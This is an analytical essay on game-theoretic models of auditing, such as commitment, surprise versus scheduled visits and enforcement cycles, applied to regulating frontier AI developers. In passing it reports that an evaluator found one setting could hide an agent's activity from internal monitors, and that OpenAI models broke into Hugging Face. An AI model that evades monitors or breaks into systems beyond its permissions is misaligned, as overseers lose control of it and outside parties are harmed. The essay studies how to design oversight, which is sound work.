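The running example shows how such a reversal can happen. Suppose the regulator can commit to an audit rate, gains 40 million from each catch, and counts each violation, caught or not, as a loss of 12 million. If it promises a rate slightly above 0.4, the developer complies and the regulator spends 0.8 million on audits. If it promises slightly less, the developer always skips the work. The regulator then makes about 7.2 million from catches after paying for audits, but this doesn't cover the 12 million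 loss, so it prefers compliance. If the value of a catch doubles to 80 million, a rate slightly below 0.4 brings in about 15.2 million after audit costs, which more than covers the loss. The regulator therefore chooses the lower rate, and violations go from none to one in every period.

A regulator that cannot commit to an audit rate has no such option, because the developer chooses its safety effort without first seeing that rate. So a legislature that lets its regulator commit should be wary of also rewarding it for catching violations. Rewarding it for completing thorough audits is safer, provided that someone can judge how thorough they were.

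### Waiting to see what happened

A promise also has a drawback, because the regulator cannot reduce its effort when there turns out to be little to investigate. Leshem and Tabbach compare a fixed promise with a policy of waiting to see how serious the violation is. Their typical case is an oil spill. Everyone can see its size, but the regulator has to find out who caused it, and doing so undoes part of the harm. A polluter who knows that a larger spill brings a more thorough investigation has a reason to keep it small.

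In the worked example above, waiting leads to slightly more non-compliance than the promise (0.49 against 0.44), but the probability of detection is only 0.30. The enforcer's combined loss from harm and enforcement is 0.4 under waiting and 0.5 under the promise. Waiting tends to be better when the sanction is low, because a promise to enforce a weak sanction deters little. The promise is better when marginal enforcement costs rise slowly. In a simpler version, where the offender's gain is proportional to the violation, the promise is better exactly when the sanction exceeds a quarter of that gain.

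A regulator cannot adjust its response to a shortfall it cannot see, so hidden safety effort does not fit the oil-spill case. Flexibility makes more sense for incidents that are already known, such as a security breach or a model's misbehaviour in public use. The regulator could promise a fixed rate of routine audits and keep its discretion over how hard to investigate incidents.

The regulator might also vary its routine audits according to what all the developers report. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* finds that, under certain assumptions, such a policy does no better than audit rates fixed in advance. The proof relies on there being so many agents that none can shift the overall pattern of reports alone, so it does not apply to a group of five developers, where any one of them can.

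### When the auditor's own effort is hidden

If a third party carries out the audits, the regulator faces a second moral hazard problem, because it cannot see how hard the auditor worked either. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) models this problem for financial audits. Until 2002, auditors of American public companies relied largely on peer review. That year, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect them.

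In the model, a company's project is good or bad with equal probability. The auditor always passes a good project, and its probability of detecting a bad one equals its effort. An overseer acting for investors can then check a clean report, and the auditor pays a penalty if the check shows it passed a bad project. Under the Judgment Regime, which represents peer review, the overseer has the expertise to form a private impression of whether the project is bad, and it sees the report before deciding how hard to check. Under the Commitment Regime, which represents government inspection, the overseer has no such impression but fixes its checking rate before the auditor starts work.

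Their equations show how much the quality of the impression matters. The figures below use an illustrative value of 0.8 of the corresponding cost parameter for both the auditor's penalty and the overseer's potential loss.

| | Chance that a check exposes a wrongly passed project | Auditor's effort | Undetected failures, as a share of all projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment, no useful impression | 37% | 0.15 | 27% |
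| Commitment | 48% | 0.19 | 21% |
| Judgment, perfect impression | 80% | 0.32 | 7% |

When an overseer with neither expertise nor a commitment sees a clean report, it thinks the project is probably good and checks only lightly. The auditor expects this and works less. A reliable impression of the project is another way to solve this problem, because the overseer concentrates its checks on bad projects and the auditor knows it. Gao and colleagues prove that the overseer prefers the Judgment Regime only when the impression is informative enough, and that a similar threshold determines which regime lets fewer failures through.

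The two thresholds can be far apart. Suppose that the overseer either learns the truth or learns nothing. With the same illustrative values, it prefers judgment once it learns the truth about 5 percent of the time, mainly because it spends less on checking good projects. But judgment lets fewer failures through only above about 27 percent. Between those thresholds, the overseer chooses judgment because it is better for the overseer overall, even though it is less safe. The second threshold matters more where the harm falls largely on people whose losses the overseer does not count, as it might with frontier AI.

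Commitment has a larger advantage when checks are more expensive, because an overseer that decides afterwards is tempted to skip them, and when penalties on the auditor are heavier. Under judgment, a heavier penalty makes the auditor work harder, but the overseer checks less because it expects better work. Under commitment, the overseer checks more because each check has a larger effect on the auditor.

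Frontier AI audits are expensive, and impressions of how risky an AI system is are still unreliable. Under the model, both are reasons to fix audit rates in advance. Better methods for measuring risk would strengthen the case for relying on judgment instead. The model assumes that a check can establish whether the auditor was wrong, which is realistic for a missing test but much less so for a disputed claim that a system is safe. It also leaves out the favours that reviewers may do for one another. This omission is serious because Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that an auditor whose independence is easily compromised can be useless even when the sanctions for fraud are very stiff.

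## When to audit: fixed dates, surprise visits and cycles of trust

A regulator that has decided how often to audit on average still has to choose the dates. One audit a year could mean a visit every January or a visit that may come on any day, and the developer will plan differently for each. The developer also sees every audit happen, so it can work out how likely another one is.

### A fixed number of audits

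Dresher's arms-control game models this problem. The inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and the inspected side keeps count of them. The smallest case has two periods, one audit and at most one violation. An undetected violation gives the developer a payoff of 1 and the regulator a payoff of -1. An audit always catches a violation committed in the same period, which reverses these payoffs.

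If the regulator still has its audit in the second period, it will use the audit, so the developer complies and both get 0. If the audit is gone, the developer violates and the regulator loses 1. We can work backwards from these outcomes to get the regulator's payoffs in the first period.

| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator audits** | −1 | 1 |
| **Regulator waits** | 0 | −1 |

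Auditing a compliant developer gives the regulator a payoff of −1 because it leaves the second period unguarded. If the regulator audits with probability *p*, its expected payoff is −*p* when the developer complies and 2*p* − 1 when the developer violates. These are equal at *p* = 1/3, and by the same reasoning the developer violates in the first period with probability 1/3. Over both periods, the developer violates successfully with probability 4/9 and is caught with probability 1/9.

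Von Stengel solved the game for any number of periods and audits. He also allowed several violations with different rewards, such as thefts of nuclear material in which the last one completes a bomb. His formulas show how a regulator should time a single audit over four quarters. If the penalty for getting caught equals the gain from a violation, the regulator should audit in each of the first three quarters with a 20 percent chance and in the last with a 40 percent chance. If the penalty is nine times the gain, the chances are about 8 percent for each of the first three quarters and 77 percent for the last. The regulator tends to hold its audit back because the developer is no longer deterred once the audit has been used.

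Even if the regulator binds itself to this schedule, the developer complies only until the audit comes and then violates if any time is left. Violations occur in 60 percent of years under the lower penalty and 23 percent under the higher one. If the regulator announces an exact number of audits, its promise is easy to check, but the developer also knows it can safely violate after the last one. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix the overall frequency of audits and use a public randomizing device to decide each visit.

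The inspector's best schedule in this game is the same whether or not he learns what happened in the periods he did not inspect, so the game fits settings with hidden effort well. But his inspections catch only violations in progress. An auditor who reads old test records can find a step the developer skipped months ago, so the timing problem changes when effort has lasting effects.

### Motivating effort and gathering information

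In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) studied a firm whose quality is either high or low and changes at random moments. The more effort the firm is making when its quality changes, the more likely that quality is to end up high. The firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high, and it pays no fines. The regulator commits to a schedule of inspections, each of which reveals the firm's current quality to the public.

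If the regulator mainly wants to motivate effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment. The firm benefits from effort today only if the effect lasts until the next inspection. Suppose the effect fades at a rate of 1 per year, and the firm works only if it expects at least half of the effect to remain at the next inspection. With fixed dates, the firm's motivation is weakest just after an inspection, so inspections must be no more than about eight months apart (0.69 years, the time the effect takes to halve). With random inspections at a rate of *m* per year, the share expected to remain is *m*/(1 + *m*) at every moment, so an average of one inspection a year is enough. The fixed schedule needs 44 percent more inspections because it motivates the firm more than necessary as each date approaches.

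If the regulator mainly wants information, fixed dates are better. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the firm's quality and would learn little from another. Its uncertainty then grows until a new inspection is worth the cost. A random inspection may come too soon, when there is still little to learn.

Varas and colleagues see both patterns in practice. Restaurant hygiene inspections are usually random, because a kitchen could clean up for a known date. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires some aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, because finding hazards in time matters most there. When a regulator wants both to stop firms from preparing for a known date and to find hazards in time, the best policy gives each firm a fixed period without inspections after each one. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately, and the rest face a constant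 chance of inspection from then on.

An AI regulator also needs both to learn about dangerous models and to keep developers working on safety. The case for fixed dates assumes that an inspection reveals quality, but an AI audit is more reliable at showing whether a developer complied than how risky its model is. That strengthens the case for random timing.

### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The best timing also depends on whether effort makes a project last longer or end sooner. Effort makes a project last longer when carelessness can wreck it, as in running a nuclear plant. Suppose a careless operator has an even chance each year of an accident that ends the project, and a careful operator has no accidents. If the regulator fixes an audit for the end of year 2, a careless operator has a 25 percent chance of lasting until the audit. If the regulator instead tosses a coin to choose between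 the end of year 1 and the end of year 3, that chance rises to 31 percent. The coin toss therefore deters carelessness more, while a careful operator still faces one audit.

A careless operator worries little about a distant audit, because an accident will probably have ended the project by then. Moving some of the audit probability to an earlier date therefore strengthens the threat more than moving the rest to a later date weakens it.

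The opposite holds when effort helps complete the project successfully, as in a start-up working on an invention. Suppose that a diligent team has an even chance each year of finishing, after which nobody needs to audit it, while an idle team never finishes. The idle team will certainly be audited under both plans, but the regulator audits the diligent team 25 percent of the time with the fixed date and 31 percent of the time with the coin toss. The fixed date therefore threatens the idle team just as much and costs the regulator less.

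*Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) summarizes the general result that, for a regulator that can commit to an inspection plan, random inspections are best when the agent must avoid a breakdown and fixed dates are best when it must achieve a breakthrough. The coin toss is not the best random plan, because an operator that gets through year 1 without an audit knows that it is safe until year 3. Keeping the chance of an audit constant over time removes that safe period.

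Random timing can greatly reduce the number of audits needed. Suppose that carelessness causes a project-ending accident every two years on average, that the developer discounts the future at 10 percent a year, and that without audits, skipping safety work would be worth 50 percent more to the developer than doing it. Suppose also that an audit always uncovers past skipping and ends the project. Fixed audits must then come every 22 months, while random ones need to come only every 40 months on average.

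Real audits miss some skipped work, which may leave no trace for a while. An auditor who found nothing last week will probably find nothing new today, so the regulator should space its audits out. If carelessness raises the risk of a breakdown only slightly, fixed dates become best again. If it raises the risk a lot, the regulator should leave a quiet period after each audit and then choose its timing at random. If skipped work in the example takes six months on average to leave a trace, the regulator should wait about ten months and then audit with a probability of 28 percent. If it doesn't audit then, it should audit at random afterwards, with a chance of just under 4 percent a month.

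The choice between fixed and surprise audits also depends on how easily the developer can repair its records. If it can do so shortly before a visit, it will neglect safety work until a known audit date approaches, so the regulator needs surprise visits. Fixed and random audits work equally well if every lapse leaves a permanent trace and effort doesn't affect how long the project lasts. Logs that the developer cannot alter can therefore reduce the need for surprise.

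Much of a frontier developer's safety work, such as restricting what AI agents can access, monitoring them, and protecting a model from theft, is meant to prevent breakdowns. As with the nuclear plant, this favours a quiet period followed by random audits. But that argument depends on accidents ending the project, and OpenAI carried on after its models broke into Hugging Face. A developer that expects to survive its accidents has less reason to discount a distant audit, so the regulator gains less from surprise.

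Release dates restore some of the effect. A developer that skips tests launches sooner, and an audit after the launch can no longer impose the delay that is part of the penalty. Research into new safety methods is closer to the start-up case, and fixed reviews suit it better, though a regulator can hardly require a developer to make discoveries.

### Trust without fines

In *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, Achim and Knoepfle (2025) considered a principal that cannot commit to inspections or impose fines. The principal might be a donor deciding whether to keep paying aid, or a company deciding whether to keep a supplier. At each moment it decides whether to approve and whether to pay for an inspection. The agent wants approval but would rather avoid effort. Trust is the principal's estimate of the probability that the agent's quality is high.

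After a clean inspection, the principal is certain of the agent's quality and has no reason to inspect again soon. The agent knows this and stops making an effort, so trust declines. For example, if conditions change every two years on average and the agent makes no effort, the probability that its quality is still high falls to 61 percent after one year and 37 percent after two.

Once trust has fallen far enough, the principal starts inspecting at random at a constant rate, and the agent does some of the work. If the agent did more, the principal would have less reason to inspect, and if it did less, the principal would inspect sooner. A clean result starts the cycle again. Achim and Knoepfle note that the US workplace safety agency also waits at least two years between inspections.

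After a failed inspection, trust falls to zero and approval stops, and the relationship can then recover or collapse. In a recovery, the agent works as hard as it can, trust slowly rises, and the principal inspects as soon as trust is high enough to make an inspection worthwhile. In a collapse, the principal expects no effort and never inspects again, so the agent has no reason to make any. The principal's expectation of effort or no effort can therefore be self-fulfilling. Messages from the agent can help the two sides settle on recovery, because both prefer it. They don't help when trust is high, because the agent then wants to be left alone. Achim and Knoepfle cite aid to Pakistan and Kenya, where donors froze payments after corruption rose and eventually resumed them after reforms.

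They also find that cheaper oversight can eliminate the equilibria in which the agent makes an effort. The agent makes that effort to earn the approval that follows a clean inspection. When inspections are cheap, the principal is quicker to inspect, the relationship is worth less to the agent, and the reward may no longer justify the effort. In the one-round audit game, by contrast, cheaper audits reduced violations.

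The result depends on approval being the agent's only reward. A large enough fine for failing would give the agent a reason to work even if the relationship were worth little. The finding therefore applies less to a regulator with real penalties than to voluntary arrangements, such as a developer that lets evaluators in because it hopes for a favourable public report. Such a developer may put less effort into safety if the evaluators return so often that a good report gives it little respite before the next evaluation.

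### Fines, self-reports and punctual audits

Achim and Knoepfle reach a very different result in *Relational enforcement*. The principal still cannot commit to inspections, but it can impose fines, and the agent reports whether it is compliant. In the equilibrium that is best for the principal, the principal inspects on fixed dates, and the agent always makes full effort and admits every lapse that occurs despite that effort.

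The regulator carries out a scheduled audit even when it already knows what it will find, because the developer is watching whether the audit happens. If an audit due on March 1 does not happen, the developer learns that the regulator has stopped paying attention and stops working on safety, which is worse for the regulator than doing the audit. With random dates, the developer cannot tell whether an audit has been skipped, so the regulator could put audits off unnoticed. Random timing therefore helps the regulator only if it can commit to carrying out its audits, in which case it would prefer random dates because they require fewer audits.

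*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, describes the cycle in detail. While the agent reports that it is compliant, it pays nothing and the principal inspects at regular intervals. When it reports a lapse, it pays a one-off fine, then a continuing fine until it fixes the problem, and the principal suspends inspections. The one-off fine rises with the time since the last inspection, so the agent gains nothing by hiding a lapse and hoping to fix it before the next visit. If an inspection finds a concealed lapse, the agent pays the maximum penalty.

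Under their formula, a higher maximum penalty lets the regulator audit less often. Suppose that conditions change once a year on average, that a developer making full effort ends up compliant after nine changes in ten, and that it discounts the future at 10 percent a year. The regulator must then audit every 20 months if the maximum penalty equals 20 years of effort costs, but only every 33 months if it equals 40 years. The developer makes full effort in both cases, whereas some violations remained in the penalty paradox.

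This equilibrium works because effort has lasting effects, so an isolated audit can deter neglect for a long time. As those effects fade faster, the cost of the necessary audits grows without limit. This is a problem for AI because developers frequently change their models and their agents' tools and permissions. A finding about last quarter's monitoring system may be weak evidence about the current one. The equilibrium also requires the developer to fear the maximum penalty and the regulator to value compliance enough to keep paying for audits that find nothing.

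Wagner and Knoepfle applied their result to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which announced in 2020 that it would select more audits for inspection at random. They warned that this might weaken oversight in the long run. But they also described ways to make random inspections credible, such as having one institution plan them and another carry them out, or publishing records that outsiders can verify. An AI regulator could use either method to get the savings from random audits.

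*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) gives another reason why a regulator might keep auditing without having promised to. In the model, a hidden risk rises and falls, and the regulator learns about it only by auditing. A regulator that audits only when its data suggest that the audit's immediate benefits will justify it does no better in the long run than one that ignores the data, because it stops auditing when the risk seems low and then misses when the risk rises. A regulator that also values what it learns continues some audits, and potential offenders respond by offending less.

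This benefit disappears if offenders can see the regulator's record of detections. The model also assumes a large population in which no offender expects its own behaviour to affect future monitoring. With five developers, each knows its own audit history and can expect its conduct to shape the regulator's next decision. The regulator's curiosity is therefore a weak substitute for a binding promise.

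### Choosing when evaluators visit a developer

In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) consider when independent evaluators should work inside a developer. These embedded assessments give evaluators much the same access to internal systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually at the company's offices. In the first one, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitored AI agents inside the company, and found that changing a single setting disguised an agent's activity so that the monitors did not cover it. Charnock and colleagues favour a continuous presence, but they also discuss four ways to time shorter visits where that is not yet feasible.

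Visits at the developer's discretion, such as the METR pilot, are the easiest to arrange. They are useful for trying out methods and building trust, but Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may invite evaluators when it expects a good result. A favourable report is therefore better evidence of what the developer did in the period it chose than of its usual practice. These visits also do little to deter skipped work, because a developer with something to hide can decline to arrange one.

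Periodic visits, for example every three months, let evaluators check whether the developer fixed earlier problems and compare results over time. They also suit a regulator that cannot commit to an audit policy, because everyone notices a missed date. However, the developer can prepare for them by selecting documents or coaching staff. This preparation matters little for records the developer cannot alter, but a lot for everyday habits, such as how carefully staff review alerts from a monitoring system.

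Visits can also follow an event, such as a large jump in a model's abilities, a change to agents' permissions or a serious incident. Evaluators then arrive when earlier findings are most likely to be out of date and new information is most valuable. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They planned to spend two days there but needed six.

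Many of these events are visible only inside the company, however, so evaluators depend on the developer to report them. Under the enforcement model, the penalty for a lapse should encourage reporting by being lower if the developer reports the lapse promptly and much higher if an audit finds that it kept quiet. Event-based visits therefore need other audits to back them up, or the developer can avoid scrutiny by not reporting the event.

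Unannounced visits let evaluators see how a company works on an ordinary day. Nuclear, food and drug inspectors use them routinely. They are harder to organize at an AI developer, because evaluators may need vetting, company laptops and supervision, and staff may have to interrupt a training run. Charnock and colleagues add that surprise is less useful where the developer could not easily manipulate what the evaluators examine. They suggest that developers would agree in advance on a period when a visit could happen. If that agreement allows only one visit, the developer can relax once the visit is over, as in Dresher's game.

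As an interim arrangement, Charnock and colleagues recommend periodic reviews, with follow-up visits after important events. The theory supports both, but it also gives a reason to add a few random checks of whatever the developer could most easily tidy up before a scheduled review. The scheduled reviews would show that the regulator is still watching, and the random checks would discourage the developer from leaving safety work until just before a review.

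Surprise checks are much easier when auditors are always present. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has committed the company to hosting an outside team with desks, laptops and ongoing access. Such a team can pick a week of agent logs at random or ask to see a training run that afternoon. It still cannot examine everything, so it has to keep the developer from predicting where it will look next. Evaluators who share an office with the staff for years may also lose some of their independence, and Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues from outside the company should regularly review their findings.

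## Whether the equilibrium is stable

An audit regime can be stable in three senses. First, neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, as in any Nash equilibrium. Second, behaviour returns to its old level after a shock, such as a quarter in which several developers reduce their safety effort at once. Third, promises to audit or to do safety work hold when payoffs change, for example when a rival's launch makes skipping tests more profitable.

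In the mixed equilibrium of the one-round game, the regulator audits in 40 percent of periods and the developer skips safety work in 10 percent. Each side is indifferent between its two actions there, so after a shock it has no incentive to go back to its old probability. The equilibrium also moves when payoffs change. If the gain from skipping rises from 20 to 30, the developer profits from skipping until the regulator reaches the new audit rate of 60 percent. If the gain rises above 50, the game no longer has a mixed equilibrium.

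### Why behaviour circles the equilibrium

Evolutionary game theory studies what happens when players copy whatever has worked for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. Its standard tool is a pair of replicator equations, in which an action spreads when it pays better than average and becomes rarer when it pays worse. Suppose that there are many developers and many inspectors, that a share *q* of the developers skip the work, and that a share *a* of the inspectors audit. Then

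d*q*/d*t* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*g* − *adF*)

d*a*/d*t* = *a*(1 − *a*)(*qdr* − *k*)

The last brackets in the two lines are, respectively, the advantage of skipping over complying and of auditing over staying away. The factor *q*(1 − *q*) reflects how often a developer that skips meets one that complies. It is zero when all developers behave alike, because nobody different is left to copy. In the running example, the brackets are 20 − 50*a* and 20*q* − 2, so violations fall whenever the audit rate is above 40 percent, and audits spread whenever the violation rate is above 10 percent.

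Suppose a shock raises the violation rate to 20 percent while the audit rate is still 40 percent. Auditing is now worthwhile, so it becomes more common and violations begin to fall. By the time violations are back at 10 percent, the audit rate has reached 49 percent, so violations keep falling, to about 4 percent. Meanwhile, audits become less common because they find too few violations. Once the audit rate drops below 40 percent, violations start to rise, but the audit rate keeps falling, to 32 percent, until violations pass 10 percent again. Both rates then rise until violations are back at 20 percent and the cycle repeats.

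The cycle neither dies out nor grows, because the quantity

*a*^*g* (1 − *a*)^(*dF* − *g*) × *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(*dr* − *k*)

never changes along the way. Whatever a change in *a* adds to it, the simultaneous change in *q* takes away. The quantity is largest at the equilibrium, so behaviour resembles a walker who circles a summit at constant height. The size of the circle depends only on where the walk begins. If half of the developers violate at the start, the violation rate swings between 50 percent and 0.1 percent, and the audit rate between 67 and 17 percent.

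Ishikawa and Fontanari derive this result for groups of unequal size and show that the averages over a full cycle equal the equilibrium rates. The penalty paradox therefore holds for the average violation rate even though the actual rate never settles. A higher penalty can also widen the swings, because it lowers the equilibrium inspection rate and so can leave the same starting point further from equilibrium. If half of the citizens offend and half of the inspectors inspect initially, a very high penalty causes the share of citizens who offend to peak close to 100 percent.

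Polyak and Zdyrski (2026), in *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?*, find the same kind of cycle in a model of drug companies and their regulators. Compliance swings between about 65 and 99 percent. A larger subsidy for compliant firms reduces the amount of regulation at the centre of the cycle but does not make the swings smaller. They fitted eight constants to indices from only eight observation years between 2010 and 2024. One cycle in the fitted model takes about a century, so these data cannot show whether such a cycle exists, and the study is more useful as an illustration of the mathematics than as a description of the industry.

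### How the regulator's response can stop the cycle

The circling occurs because the audit rate lags behind the violation rate. In *Inspection and crime prevention*, Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) replaced the population of inspectors with a single inspector who sees the current violation rate and immediately chooses the best audit rate for it. Each additional audit costs the inspector more than the last. They prove that behaviour then settles at a mixed equilibrium.

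In the running example, suppose that auditing at rate *a* costs 2.5*a*². The inspector's best audit rate is then four times the violation rate, up to a maximum of 1, and the equilibrium is still 40 percent audits and 10 percent violations. If violations rise to 15 percent, the audit rate immediately rises to 60 percent and violations start to fall. The audit rate falls with them and is back at 40 percent when violations reach 10 percent, so violations stop falling there.

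This result depends on regulators having up-to-date information. Polyak and Zdyrski also have their regulators respond to conduct from 18 months earlier, roughly the interval between inspections of a drug plant. The regulators then overshoot, and the next trough in compliance deepens from 65 to 55 percent. *Population Dynamics of Tax Avoidance with Crowding Effects* (Lorenz, 2017) likewise finds that tax law cannot reach an equilibrium if the government responds too late to changes in tax avoidance.

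An AI regulator would be late to notice a rise in violations because it would catch so few. With five developers, it would have a 45 percent chance of catching nobody in two years at the equilibrium violation rate, and a 20 percent chance if that rate doubled.

### What chance does in small groups

The replicator equations assume populations so large that an action can become very rare but never disappear. Ishikawa and Fontanari also simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, with 100,000 runs for each setting. At each step, a citizen and an inspector compare their payoffs with those of a random peer and may copy a peer who did better. Chance moves the groups from one circle to another until an action dies out, and nobody can bring it back because everyone only copies. Every run ends with either all citizens offending or none.

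Very high penalties usually end in no offending, because the cycle passes close to zero offending, where a small chance fluctuation can eliminate the last offenders. Penalties barely above the gain from crime also work well, because the cycle passes close to universal inspection, and once every inspector inspects, offending is never worthwhile. Intermediate penalties are the worst because they most often end with everyone offending.

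High penalties succeed partly because of how the simulation sets the speed at which inspectors and those they inspect switch strategies. The same scaling factor applies to both groups and grows with the penalty, so a higher penalty makes inspectors slower to stop inspecting. A real regulator might not respond that way.

When there are very few inspectors for each citizen, the outcome depends on the starting violation rate and not on the penalty, because the inspectors all settle on one action before the citizens have changed much. If the violation rate starts above *k*/*r*, the rate at which an inspection breaks even, all the inspectors inspect and violations die out. If it starts below *k*/*r*, they all stop inspecting before they have secured compliance, and every citizen ends up committing violations despite the good initial record.

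Much of this does not apply to five developers and one regulator. A developer can think of skipping a test without copying anyone, and a regulator that has stopped auditing can start again, so neither extreme has to be permanent. Copying is also difficult when effort is hidden, because a company can see that a rival released a model early but not whether the rival skipped tests to do so. So the exact probabilities from the simulations are of little use here.

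Chance matters more among frontier AI developers than in the simulations. When one of five developers switches between complying and violating, the violation rate moves by 20 percentage points, twice the equilibrium rate. An early period with few violations is also dangerous, as it is in the simulations. A regulator that disbands its audit team after a good first year may need years to replace the scarce specialists, and developers would know that in the meantime.

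### Overshooting when effort comes in degrees

An adjustment process describes a few players who watch and respond to each other better than a model of imitation does. In the continuous-effort game with rising audit costs, the developer's best response is *e* = *Ba*, where *B* = *dF*/40, and the regulator's is *a* = *A*(1 − *e*), where *A* = *dr*/20. In the running example, *A* is 1. At a penalty of 100, *B* is 1.25 and equilibrium effort is 0.56. At a penalty of 200, *B* is 2.5 and equilibrium effort is 0.71.

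Suppose each side chooses its best response to what the other did in the previous round. If the penalty is 100 and effort starts 0.1 above equilibrium, the regulator cuts its audit rate to 0.1 below equilibrium. The developer then cuts effort to 0.125 below equilibrium, the regulator raises its audit rate to 0.125 above, and effort rises to 0.156 above. Each pair of responses multiplies the size of the deviation by *AB*, so the deviation grows whenever *AB* is greater than 1. At a penalty of 200, the same initial deviation drives effort to its maximum of 1 in the fourth round and to zero in the sixth.

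Now suppose that each side moves only a share *s* of the way towards its best response. The size of a disturbance then changes each round by an average factor of

√((1 − *s*)² + *s*²*AB*).

Behaviour settles when this factor is below 1, which happens when *s* is less than 2/(1 + *AB*). This upper limit on *s* is about 0.89 when the penalty is 100 and about 0.57 when it is 200.

| Share of the way each side moves | Disturbance per round, penalty 100 | Disturbance per round, penalty 200 |
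|---|---|---|
| 1 | grows 12% | grows 58% |
| 0.7 | shrinks 16% | grows 15% |
| 0.5 | shrinks 25% | shrinks 6% |
| 0.25 | shrinks 20% | shrinks 15% |

Doubling the penalty therefore raises equilibrium effort but narrows the range of adjustment speeds at which behaviour reaches the equilibrium. Even at speeds where behaviour settles under both penalties, it can settle much more slowly under the higher one. When each side moves halfway, a shock takes between two and three rounds to halve at a penalty of 100, and about ten at 200.

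The regulator can prevent the overshooting on its own. Even if the developer always moves all the way to its best response, behaviour settles as long as the regulator moves less than 1/*AB* of the way to its own, which is 80 percent at the lower penalty and 40 percent at the higher. Multi-year audit budgets would slow the regulator's adjustment in this way. Small changes based on current information reduce the overshooting, but large changes based on old information make it worse.

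A promised audit rate removes the feedback between the regulator and the developer. A shock to the developer's effort doesn't change the audit rate, so the developer returns to its best response in the next round. Commitment thus makes effort more stable as well as higher, as long as the payoffs stay the same and the regulator keeps its promise.

### When payoffs change and then change back

A temporary change in payoffs can do lasting damage if developers also care about what the others do. Kolokoltsov and colleagues added a social norm to their model, so that breaking the law is more uncomfortable when few others break it. Compliance then strengthens the norm, which encourages more compliance, so the same fine can support either a low or a high crime rate, depending on history. An inspector can cut fines several times with little effect before one more small cut makes crime jump. Restoring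 the old fine does not bring crime back down.

Suppose a regulator commits to a 41 percent audit rate, so a developer that skips safety work faces an expected penalty of 20.5. While most other developers comply, it also faces embarrassment equivalent to a loss of 6, for a total of 26.5. Developers all comply when the gain from skipping is 25, but all skip after a new competitor raises it to 28. When the competitor leaves and the gain returns to 25, they keep skipping because the embarrassment is gone and the expected penalty alone is too small. The regulator must then audit more than half the time until most developers comply again, after which 41 percent is enough.

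*Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) describes a similar argument for short bursts of intensive enforcement where compliance by some firms encourages others to comply. When safety effort is hidden, the norm depends on what developers believe about each other, so a credible leak that one of them skipped its tests could weaken the norm even if all the others had done theirs. A developer's own safety framework is especially vulnerable to changed payoffs, because the company can revise it when it becomes expensive to keep.

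### Auditing past violators more often

When a regulator deals with the same companies for years, it can also base its audit rate on their record. Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) treats enforcement as a repeated game in which both sides do better in the long run by passing up short-term gains. Companies may then cooperate even if they feel no moral duty to obey.

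Winston Harrington developed a model in 1988 to explain why American firms often obeyed pollution rules that regulators barely enforced. Heyes cites Harrington's figures for Connecticut, where about 800 known violations in an average year led to only 21 penalties, averaging $221. In the model, the regulator divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group, which faces more inspections and higher fines. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm found complying in the strict group has a chance of moving back.

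*An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) gives an example in which a firm complies even though the expected fine is less than the cost of compliance. Compliance costs 200 per period. The regulator inspects the lenient group 20 percent of the time with a fine of 50, and the strict group 50 percent of the time with a fine of 300. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient one, and firms discount each future period by 10 percent. In the strict group, the expected fine is only 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate. But complying also brings a 45 percent chance of release, which adds about 112 to the value of complying. The total benefit is about 262, which exceeds the cost.

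In the lenient group, however, the firm always violates, and it spends 69 percent of its time there. The regulator can do better by releasing firms more slowly. If the chance of release after a passed inspection is 25 percent, the firm complies 62 percent of the time and the average inspection rate is 38 percent. Purely random inspections at that rate would not deter any firm, even with a fine of 300.

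The higher compliance is less robust to changes in payoffs. With a 90 percent chance of release, the firm keeps complying in the strict group until compliance costs about 350. With a 25 percent chance, it stops complying at about 206, and above that cost it violates in every period. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's results need not hold when the regulator doesn't know firms' costs, as is likely in frontier AI.

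The scheme also requires the regulator to commit to its inspection plan, because the plan directs most inspections at the firms that comply. Without that commitment, the regulator would move its inspectors to the lenient group, where all the violations are. Release from the strict group would then be worth less, and firms there would lose much of their reason to comply.

Regulators do use past records. The US Environmental Protection Agency imposes high fines on repeat offenders and designates them as high-priority violators (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, *Escalation of Scrutiny*, 2018). But Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* (1999) offers a rival explanation for Harrington's puzzle, in which an agency tolerates violations in some areas in return for compliance in others. Suppose each of two duties costs a firm 15 and the maximum fine for neglecting either is 10. A regulator that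 punishes every violation gets no compliance, while one that overlooks the first duty in exchange for the second gets compliance with the second. Heyes warns that private lawsuits can undermine both the use of past records and these trades, because a firm has less reason to cooperate if outsiders punish what the regulator agreed to overlook.

Partial compliance is not enough for tests that a developer must never skip. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen 2001) shows that Harrington's two groups have no advantage over ordinary random inspections when the goal is full compliance. A firm that would comply in either group has the same costs in both, so the prospect of moving to the strict group does not deter it from violating. The expected penalty in the lenient group must therefore be enough to deter violations by itself.

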